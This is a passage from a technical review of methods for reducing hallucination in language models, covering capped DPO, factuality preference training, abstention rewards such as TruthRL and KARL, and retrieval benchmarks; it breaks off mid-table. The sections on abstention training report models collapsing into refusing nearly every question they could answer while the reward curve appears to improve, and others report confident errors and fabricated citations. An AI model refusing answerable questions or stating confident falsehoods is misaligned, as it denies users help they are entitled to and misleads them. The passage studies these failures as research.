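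The cap varies little in practice. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, so an entropy of 0.9, about the tuned model's average, lowers the cap only from 3.8 to 3.5. In a trial on 2,000 questions, a fixed cap worked almost as well as the adjustable one, with 142 confident errors to the adjustable cap's 138. The cap also takes effect late, since the pressure has already fallen to about 4% of its initial strength at *βD* = 3.8. It makes a real difference only if training repeats the same pairs many times.

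### The 35.3% reduction

Capped DPO's headline result, a reduction of up to 35.3% in confident errors, comes from a long training run. Huang, Li and colleagues trained the tuned Mistral 7B on the same 3,000 pairs for up to ten epochs, or passes through the pairs. Before this extra training, the model made 1,615 confident errors and answered 47.8% of the questions correctly.

| Epochs | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Reduction | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO |
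|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 21.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 47.6% |

After eight epochs, ordinary DPO has added almost 800 confident errors and lowered accuracy by four points. A developer who monitored accuracy would have stopped training long before then. The cap mostly prevents this damage. With it, the model makes only 3.5% fewer confident errors after eight epochs than it did before the extra training, and 8.4% fewer after ten.

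After one epoch of training, models trained with the cap made 2.4% to 10.8% fewer errors than those trained with ordinary DPO, across four starting models. The 10.8% reduction was from 102 errors to 91. These reductions are about as small as those from the test-time methods, and the comparison favours the cap because its baseline includes the errors that ordinary DPO adds.

Raising *β*, an existing DPO setting, can limit confident errors nearly as well as the cap. When Huang, Li and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.2, one epoch of ordinary DPO produced 1,595 confident errors, compared with 1,593 for the capped version. For Qwen3 8B, ordinary DPO didn't widen the gap uncontrollably, and the cap brought no benefit. The cap may still help if training runs too long or *β* is set too low.

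*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) gives another reason to watch more than the DPO gap during training. In tests with Llama 2 7B, a wider gap correlated with worse logical reasoning (−0.91). Some of the damage from training with a high *β* remained after the researchers lowered it, so raising *β* to avoid confident errors may harm the model in other ways.

### Preference pairs that reward accuracy

Preference training can also reduce false statements, especially when the pairs reward accuracy. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing the preferred answer for DPO. One checked the claims in each answer against Wikipedia. The other used the model's own confidence in the claims and needed no outside source.

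Preference tuning with Wikipedia checks improved factual accuracy by at least 23% on biographies and 12% on medical questions, compared with RLHF models and with methods that change how a model chooses its tokens. The answers often contained more correct facts as well as fewer false ones, so the improvement didn't come only from saying less. Training on the model's own confidence also reduced errors on both tasks. This is the closest training equivalent of SelfCheckGPT and has the same weakness: if the model is confident in a false claim, the training will probably reinforce it.

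Training a model to imitate better answers can make it hallucinate more. In *FLAME* (2024), DPO reduced errors in biographies when the model itself wrote both answers in each pair and the preferred answer was the one with the better fact-checking score. When the preferred answers came from a version of the model with access to retrieved documents, the trained model hallucinated more than it had before DPO. Those answers probably contained facts the model had never learned, so training taught it to write such details whether or not it knew them.

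Deleting doubtful claims can make an answer more accurate, so the preferred answers in factuality training are often shorter. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that DPO can therefore train a model to give much shorter answers. The model may then make fewer false claims but also leave out true ones.

More recent work corrects ordinary preference data instead of replacing it. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) labels each answer as factual or not and swaps the pair if people preferred a false answer to a true one. Its version of DPO also pushes harder on pairs where only one answer is factual. For Qwen3 8B, the hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. Such swaps may only occasionally be needed, since helpfulness and truthfulness conflict in only a small subset of preference pairs, according to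 *Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*.

These results are compatible with a rise in confident errors, because the factuality studies count false statements, while *The Alignment Paradox* counts wrong answers that have a high probability. Training can reduce the number of false statements and still make the remaining errors harder to detect. The factuality studies don't show whether sampling still works on the trained model, so a developer who plans to combine sampling with training would need to test this.

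The computing resources needed for training depend partly on how many parameters it adjusts. Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Towards Lightweight Reliability* that full fine-tuning of a Gemma 3 model adjusts all 12.3 billion parameters. QLoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the model, adjusts 148 million, or 1.2% as many.

### From small open models to frontier models

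The largest model in *The Alignment Paradox* has 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models have. Results from larger open models suggest that tuning damages calibration less as model size increases. The table lists the calibration errors that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported on MMLU, in percentage points, for each base model and for its tuned version in the chat format.

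| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 6.6 → 16.7 | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B and 30B) | 4.3 → 24.2 | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B and 27B) | 6.2 → 42.1 | 10.3 → 24.5 |

In each family, the larger model's error rose at most about half as much as the smaller one's. But the larger models also answered more questions correctly, which limits how overconfident they can be. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and, after accounting for this limit, found little relation between accuracy and calibration among overconfident models.

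Evidence on commercial models is mixed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, note that every model in OpenAI's original SimpleQA study overstated its confidence. Agreement between samples predicted correctness poorly for GPT-4.1 in Ding's audit but well for o1-preview on SimpleQA, so a tuned commercial model can still give useful agreement scores.

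The training recipe may matter more than model size. The rate at which all ten samples agreed differed more than fiftyfold between Tülu 3 and Qwen3 14B. Developers have changed their recipes since, in some cases by rewarding models for admitting ignorance. Reasoning before answering can also turn overconfidence into underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school mathematics problems, meaning the majority answer was right more often than its share of the samples suggested, but overconfident on harder problems.

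The small-model experiments therefore give good evidence that tuning can turn visible doubt into confident error, but their multiples of 10 to 35 are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a current commercial model. Outsiders usually can't repeat the comparison on commercial models because it requires access to the base version and its token probabilities.

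## Training rewards for saying "I don't know"

Most training and testing gives a model no reason to admit ignorance. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average (0.01) than "I don't know" (0). Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests will change little while the main tests still reward guessing.

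### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right and *t* the confidence a developer wants before the model answers. If an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and an abstention scores 0, the expected score for answering is

*E* = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

The average score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At 75%, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

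Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in each question, much as I-CALM puts payoffs in a prompt. If the penalty is hidden, only a model that is always right can do best under every possible penalty. A developer can also use the same scores as a training reward, which changes the model's behavior even when the prompt doesn't include penalties.

### Why calibrated models must hallucinate

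An earlier theorem may seem to rule out this kind of improvement. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no general rule can predict. Suppose the training text contains *n* such facts, all true. With a probability of at least 99%, the share *H* of the model's own statements of this kind that are false satisfies

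*H* ≥ *M* − *C* − 300*F*/*W* − 7/√*n*

*M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by *n*. *C* measures miscalibration, *F* is the number of true facts, and *W* is the number of equally plausible false ones. If *W* is vastly larger than *F*, a perfectly calibrated model trained on a million facts, half of which appear exactly once, will make false statements at least 49.3% of the time.

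A calibrated model, as defined here, produces each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in ordinary text. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many others the text missed. A calibrated model must devote a matching share of its output to these unseen facts, but it can't distinguish the true statements from the other possible ones, and nearly all of the possible statements are false. The proof assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. The theorem sets no minimum hallucination rate for facts that appear several times or for arithmetic.

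A model can escape the bound by abstaining, but it gives up this kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version of the theorem also covers questions and abstentions. If 90% of the birthday questions in the training text are followed by answers and the other 10% by "I don't know", a model that always says "I don't know" has a miscalibration of 0.9, which reduces the bound to zero or less. The theorem therefore applies to a base model that imitates its training text well, and later training can move the model away from that imitation. A model that abstains can still be calibrated in the usual sense, with confidence that matches its accuracy.

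### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Kalai's rule with a threshold of 50%. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training compares them with one another. A judge model assigns each answer a reward *r* by checking it against the known answer. The answer's advantage is

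*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group has two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.25, and the advantages are 1.51 for the right answers, 0.30 for the abstentions and −0.90 for the wrong answers. If four answers were right and two wrong, the abstentions' advantage would be −0.30. Training therefore encourages abstention only when wrong answers outnumber right ones. If abstentions also earned −1, as in the two-valued reward that Wei and colleagues used for comparison, training would discourage them as strongly as errors.

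They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a factual test, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives Llama's results on other CRAG questions as percentages, with abstentions making up the rest. R-Tuning teaches the model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. RLKF is a preference-training method based on how consistently the model answers.

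| Method | Right, no retrieval | Wrong, no retrieval | Right, with retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 40.1 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 28.9 | 71.1 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 48.4 | 33.1 |
| RLHF | 36.7 | 35.3 | 52.7 | 39.7 |
| RLKF | 32.2 | 32.8 | 49.5 | 30.6 |
| Two-valued reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 60.3 | 39.5 |
| TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 56.6 | 19.4 |

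Without retrieval, TruthRL removed 28.2 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost only 1.4 right ones. With retrieval, right answers also increased. Some of that gain comes from reinforcement learning in general, since training with the two-valued reward raised accuracy even more. TruthRL gave 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than that version. If the two-valued version had abstained at random on as many questions as TruthRL did, it would have given about 46 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so TruthRL's abstentions are far from random.

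The training also carried over to other tests. On school math problems, Llama's errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose slightly, while R-Tuning made it refuse 91.3% of the problems. Llama also became more confident overall, but fewer of its confident answers were wrong, whereas DPO increased confident errors.

Qwen lost more correct answers. Averaged over four tests without retrieval, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. On two of those tests, R-Tuning had a slightly better net score (correct answers minus wrong ones).

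### Tuning the reward

If abstaining earns *r* points instead of 0, and right and wrong answers still earn 1 and −1, answering has the higher expected reward when *p*, the chance of being right, is above (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried *r* values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for Llama with retrieval, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As *r* rose, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%.

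They conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but their measure of success also gives abstentions 0 points. If each abstention were worth half a point, the reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which a training experiment can't determine.

The same reward can also affect two models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. Before training, without the option to abstain, Granite 3.3 2B got 46.8% right and Qwen3 4B got 67.5%. The table gives percentages after training.

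| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1, 50.8, 0 | 60.6, 39.3, 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4, 46.4, 7 | 60.0, 33.3, 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15, 6, 78 | 55.7, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10.3, 41 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the jump in Granite's refusals from 7% to 78% is much too large to be noise. The jump occurs when the threshold rises above Granite's original accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy stays above the threshold in every row.

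Starting with too few abstentions can also be a problem, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training and never afterwards. Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the model on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". This version abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. With reinforcement learning alone, the model got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the extra step led to about four fewer right answers for each error it removed.

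### Training that collapses into constant refusal

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation for jumps like Granite's. Suppose a model gets half the training questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time, and it earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 4.5 for an error. Answering everything scores −1.75 on average, refusing everything scores 0, and answering only the easy half scores best, at about 0.23. But much of the model's tendency to answer is common to all questions, so penalties for errors on the hard half also make it less likely to answer the easy half.

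A model that almost always refuses has few chances to recover. If *a* is its probability of answering, the push from the reward is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model (the KL penalty), but its pull back towards that model shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.75 towards 0, so the training curve appears to show progress.

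Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a mix of easy and hard questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7B model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered after more than 6,000, but this was a single run.

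Another problem is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel out the size of the penalty. Suppose the model abstains in seven of eight responses and answers wrongly in the other. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. When answers are this rare, the model learns a confidence threshold of 50% for answering, whatever threshold the developer intended.

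TruthRL's penalty is 1, which already corresponds to 50%, so this distortion does not affect it. Che and colleagues also suggest that retrieval may have kept TruthRL's training data from meeting the conditions for collapse. Before training, Llama's net score on CRAG was indeed positive with retrieval (5.3) but negative without it (−4.4), and TruthRL didn't refuse everything in either case. A negative average may therefore make collapse possible but not certain.

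Other groups have seen constant refusal in practice. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. Under these rewards, answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 5%, but the model refused 99.9% of the questions. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of successful searches, it refused only 23.9%, even with an abstention reward of 0.2.

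### Adjusting the reward to what the model knows

One way to avoid needless refusals is to reward abstention only on questions that seem beyond the model. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates which questions these are during training, from the group of answers that GRPO uses. If at least one answer in the group is right, right answers earn 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. The estimate changes as the model learns, but checking it requires the correct answers.

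KARL trains in two stages. In the first, half the data uses the full KARL reward. The other half uses a simpler reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, which raises accuracy without pushing the model to abstain. The second stage uses only the full reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the simpler reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether and did not relearn to abstain in the second.

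The researchers trained on Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, and compared KARL with their own run of TruthRL's reward. The table gives percentages on questions from the same collection.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
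| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

Models trained with KARL give more right answers than those trained with TruthRL's reward, but also more wrong ones. For Qwen, KARL adds 14.4 right answers and 19.1 wrong ones per 100 questions. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first using a score that penalises low coverage. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, TruthRL's reward scores higher for Qwen, 6.8 to 2.1.

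The extra errors probably come from how KARL defines a question the model can answer. KARL penalises abstention if a group of eight answers contains a right one, which has an 83% chance of happening even when the model is right only 20% of the time. This may be useful early in training, when the model can still learn to answer correctly more often, but it also encourages answers that are probably wrong.

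TruthRL's reward was also less stable in these experiments. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All the answers in each group then had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped learning.

Zhang and colleagues set the abstention reward for each question before training begins. If an earlier version of the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the starting reward is 1 − *p*^*γ*, where *γ* is a setting between 0 and 1. When *p* is 30%, the reward is 0.70 if *γ* is 1 but 0.21 if *γ* is 0.2, so a lower *γ* encourages the model to keep searching. During training, the reward falls if the model refuses more often than expected. With *γ* at 0.2 and fine-tuning beforehand, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28%, while right answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

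Not every adjustment of this kind helps. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps TruthRL's reward but adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p* is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. This strengthens the training signal for or against abstaining but leaves the threshold at 50%. The method had a better abstention score than TruthRL's reward on only 17 of 31 data sets, and Pan and colleagues trained each version only once.

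### Learning a policy or selecting answers

Che and colleagues' own remedy is to take abstention out of training. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and the system decides afterwards which answers to show. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in their experiments is

*R* = 2*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

The squared term is lowest on average when *c* matches the real chance of being right. With that term alone, a model could also do well by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The 2*Y* term removes that incentive. On the mixture that had caused the collapse, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal states, so it is still unknown whether this works with confidence stated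 in words.

A developer may not need to retrain the answering model if the decision to abstain can wait until after the answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3 14B. For a threshold *τ*, the score is 1 − *τ* for a right answer, −*τ* for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which is Kalai's rule on a different scale.

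For policy learning, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to choose between a short answer and "I don't know". They tried four versions, which differed in how many responses the training compared, whether each question appeared with one threshold or several, and whether the reward changed with the threshold. They trained each version with three different random seeds.

For answer selection, they left the model unchanged and decided whether to show each answer it gave. The simpler selector asks the same model whether its answer is true and compares the scores it gives to the tokens "True" and "False". If *z* is the difference between these scores, the estimated chance of being right is

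*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*αz* + *β*)))

The researchers fitted *α* and *β* on 500 labelled questions. The system shows the answer only if *p* is above *τ*. The learned selector works the same way, but a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, changes how the model judges the answer. These weights don't change the answer itself.

The table averages results over thresholds of 65% and 85%, which were not used in training the policy. The results cover 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting documents. The policy figures are for the best-scoring version.

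| Method | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong among answers | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best trained policy | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Original model's score, not calibrated | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Original model's score, calibrated | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
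| Learned selector, calibrated | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector gave about 264 right answers and 45 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, compared with about 156 right and 46 wrong for the simpler calibrated filter. Most of the extra answers came from the 85% threshold, where the simpler filter showed only two of the 2,000 answers. The difference in score was positive for every seed, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.026. Fitting only *α* and *β* on the learned selector's training data brought no improvement, so the gain came from judging the answers better, with AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.85.

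None of the four trained policies scored higher on average than the simpler filter. The effects of the training choices varied greatly between seeds, and no difference between the versions was statistically reliable. A possible reason is that the threshold *τ* affects training only when a group contains both answers and abstentions. If all eight responses are answers, raising *τ* lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average reward removes the change.

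These results don't show that selection is better than policy learning in general, because the learned selector had 2,000 training questions and each policy had 504. Terven and colleagues also did not plan a direct statistical comparison between policies and selectors. TruthRL used different data and had a model judge correctness, whereas this study required an exact match with a listed answer. The selector was faster to train, taking about 40 minutes per run plus time to prepare the training answers, compared with two hours for a policy. However, it adds a scoring step to every question, while a trained policy only generates its usual single answer.

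Answer selection also requires some training and doesn't work with every chatbot. Both selectors need token scores and labelled questions, and the learned one needs access to the weights. The simpler filter is closer to the sampling methods because a developer only has to fit two numbers, much as semantic entropy needs labelled questions to set a conformal threshold.

On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than always abstaining. At the 65% threshold, at most 35% of the learned selector's answers should have been wrong, but 45.7% were. The researchers had calibrated it on TriviaQA and did not adjust it for the new questions. Strict marking explains part of the problem. An annotator checked ChatGPT's proposed labels for 150 responses from both tests and judged that the automatic marking had counted 40 correct responses as wrong. Correcting those labels raised the selector's NQ-Open score to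 −0.004, still no better than abstaining.

### Consistency as a training reward

Developers can also use the comparison behind SelfCheckGPT during training. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) first looked for factual errors in the reasoning of two 4B versions of Qwen3 on mathematics problems. A stronger model found the faulty step and turned the fact involved into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with hallucinations, the Qwen3 model answered that question correctly. As with Chain-of-Verification, it had the fact but failed to use it in a longer text.

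These errors may vary between attempts, so comparing attempts can help locate them. GRPO already produces several solutions to each problem. Hu and colleagues use the model to judge whether each reasoning step agrees with the other solutions, scoring support as 1, contradiction as −1 and neither as 0. They then adjust each step's advantage so that training favours consistent steps over inconsistent ones in the same solution.

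This step score uses no outside source, but the full method still needs correct answers because it rewards solutions for their final answers and gives more weight to agreement with successful solutions.

The method had a small effect on hallucination in the reported tests. With the base version of Qwen3 4B, it scored 52.4 on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, compared with 51.1 for ordinary GRPO and 54.3 for another method that rewards individual steps. Most gains in mathematics were also modest. The largest, from 26.7% to 43.3% on the 2025 AIME competition, amounts to five of 30 problems.

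### Abstention in current commercial models

Results on AA-Omniscience suggest that some commercial models now abstain far more selectively, but the benchmark's hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out right answers. A model that gets 90% of the questions right and answers the rest wrong has a rate of 100%. By the same measure, TruthRL reduced Llama's rate on CRAG without retrieval from 74% to 27%. The version with the two-valued reward never abstained, so its rate is 100%, even though it gave more right answers than TruthRL.

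Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's model got at least 45% of the questions right, so its 4.2% rate means it answered no more than 2.3% of all questions incorrectly. Voss also cites Stanford's AI Index 2026, in which the best of 25 models, Grok 4.2, had a hallucination rate of about 22%, though the index may have used an earlier version of the benchmark.

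Laboratories don't disclose enough about their training for readers to attribute such a low rate to an abstention reward or any other single method. Better factual knowledge, preference tuning and prompt instructions could all contribute, and the benchmark measures only their combined effect.

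## Retrieval and web search

Retrieval can supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as a person's birthday, if someone has published it and the system finds the page. Without retrieval, a model that has learned to abstain can only avoid giving a wrong date. But retrieval also adds steps that can fail, and a reader may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with a link.

### From a question to a cited answer

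Suppose a user has been discussing Adam Kalai with a chatbot and asks, "When is his birthday?" The system first writes a search query, replacing "his" with the name. A search program then ranks pages or passages by how well they match the query. Older programs such as BM25 look for shared words. Most current systems use an embedding model to compare meanings, according to *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of false documents in retrieval systems. The system picks a few results, opens some, and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt. Finally, the model writes an answer and cites the pages it used.

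Each step can fail. The user may have misspelled the name, or no page may give the date. The search may return a page about another Adam Kalai. The model may also have the right page but report the wrong date from it, such as the date the page was last updated. That error is the hardest for a reader to notice, because the link leads to a page about the right person.

Let *s* be the share of questions for which the search finds a page with the answer. If the model misreports that page in a share *m* of those cases, and answers wrongly in a share *h* of the cases where the search fails, the rate of wrong answers is

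*E* = *sm* + (1 − *s*)*h*

With *s* at 80%, *m* at 5% and *h* at 50%, 14% of the answers are wrong. A search program that found the answer 90% of the time would lower this to 9.5%. With the original search program, a model that always abstained after a failed search would give wrong answers 4% of the time.

Models often answer anyway. In the TruthRL experiments, before any abstention training, retrieved documents gave Llama 3.1 8B about nine more right answers per 100 questions but only one fewer wrong answer. Nearly all of the gain came from abstaining less often.

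### Facts that only a search can supply

A model can't have learned today's news in training. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues questioned six models with web search about BBC reports every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they asked 25 new multiple-choice questions in each of six languages. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

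Four of the models got more than 90% right: Gemini 3 Flash (95.6%), Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%). GPT-5 got 85% and GPT-4o mini 69%. Gemini 3 Flash had written the questions, which may have helped it. When the models weren't given options to choose from, accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points. All six did worst in Hindi, where they often cited English-language pages.

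Three models classified the causes of the errors by majority vote. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, was also among the six models tested. In 38.8% of cases, the search had failed to find a useful source. In another 32.7%, the model had found a source on the right topic, but its details didn't answer the question. For example, an early report of an accident might give a different number of injured people from the later report the question was based on. The remaining causes included misreading and confused dates. Better search would therefore probably remove more of these errors than more careful reading would.

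The researchers also put one false detail into each question and added the option "insufficient information to answer". Grok 4 still got 70% right, but GPT-5 got only 19%, close to the roughly 17% expected from guessing among the six options. A search doesn't reliably protect a user who starts from a mistaken belief.

Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 254 questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful results, and labelled each question by how often its answer changes. The table gives the percentage of right answers for two of the models.

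| Answer changes | GPT-4.1, no search | GPT-4.1, search | DeepSeek-R1, no search | DeepSeek-R1, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 21.5 | 17.7 | 32.9 | 15.2 |
| Over several years | 18.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 9.9 |
| Usually within a year | 1.6 | 17.2 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| All questions | 15.0 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

Without search, GPT-4.1 correctly answered one of the 64 questions whose answers change quickly, compared with 11 when it could search. On questions whose answers never change, it went from 17 right to 14 with search, a drop small enough to be chance. DeepSeek-R1 lost about half of its right answers overall when it used search, nearly all of them on questions with stable or slowly changing answers.

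The two models searched differently, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-4.1 used ChatGPT's built-in search, while the researchers pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt. DeepSeek-R1 therefore couldn't reject the results and try another query.

Newer models handled these questions much better. With search, GPT-5's score rose from 37.8% to 63.8% and GPT-5 mini's from 16.9% to 60.2%. GPT-5 mini scored less than half as high as GPT-5 without search but nearly caught up with it, so search can make up for much of the information a cheaper model lacks. However, Pham and colleagues tested both models after publishing the questions, so the models may have found the answers online.

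These scores are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote the questions until several models repeatedly failed. The test does show that more computation doesn't reliably make up for bad search results. On the 111 hardest questions, additional reasoning effort often left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. In another version, the researchers placed one useful document among 12 to 30 that looked relevant but didn't help. Models often failed to identify the useful one, although its position in the prompt mattered less than it had for older models.

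### HalluHard: following the citations

Search has nearly solved short factual questions with a single answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5 with thinking and web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers may be wrong. They therefore built a test of long answers with citations.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. Of the legal questions, 200 come from a 2025 study of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, and a model wrote the other 50 in the style of bar exams. Half of the research questions are about little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the rest are about papers with more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published treatment guidelines. After each of the first two answers, another model writes a follow-up question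 based on the conversation. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

An automatic judge then checks five claims from each answer. For each claim, it can run up to five searches, with five results each, and read web pages and PDF files in full. It keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words, and checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

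In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A check that only looked for the paper's title would have passed this claim.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims. The judge matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of references, and on whether the source supported the claim in 87.9% of cases. An earlier judge that read only the short extracts on a search results page matched it on support in 81.8% of cases. The students agreed with each other on 92.5%, so some of these cases are debatable. The published rates are probably reliable enough to compare models that differ by 20 or 30 points, but not by two or three.

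Hallucination is measured differently for coding because code rarely includes citations. A whole response counts as a hallucination if it installs a package that doesn't exist, imports something the package doesn't contain, or uses a nonexistent function or argument.

The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
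|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
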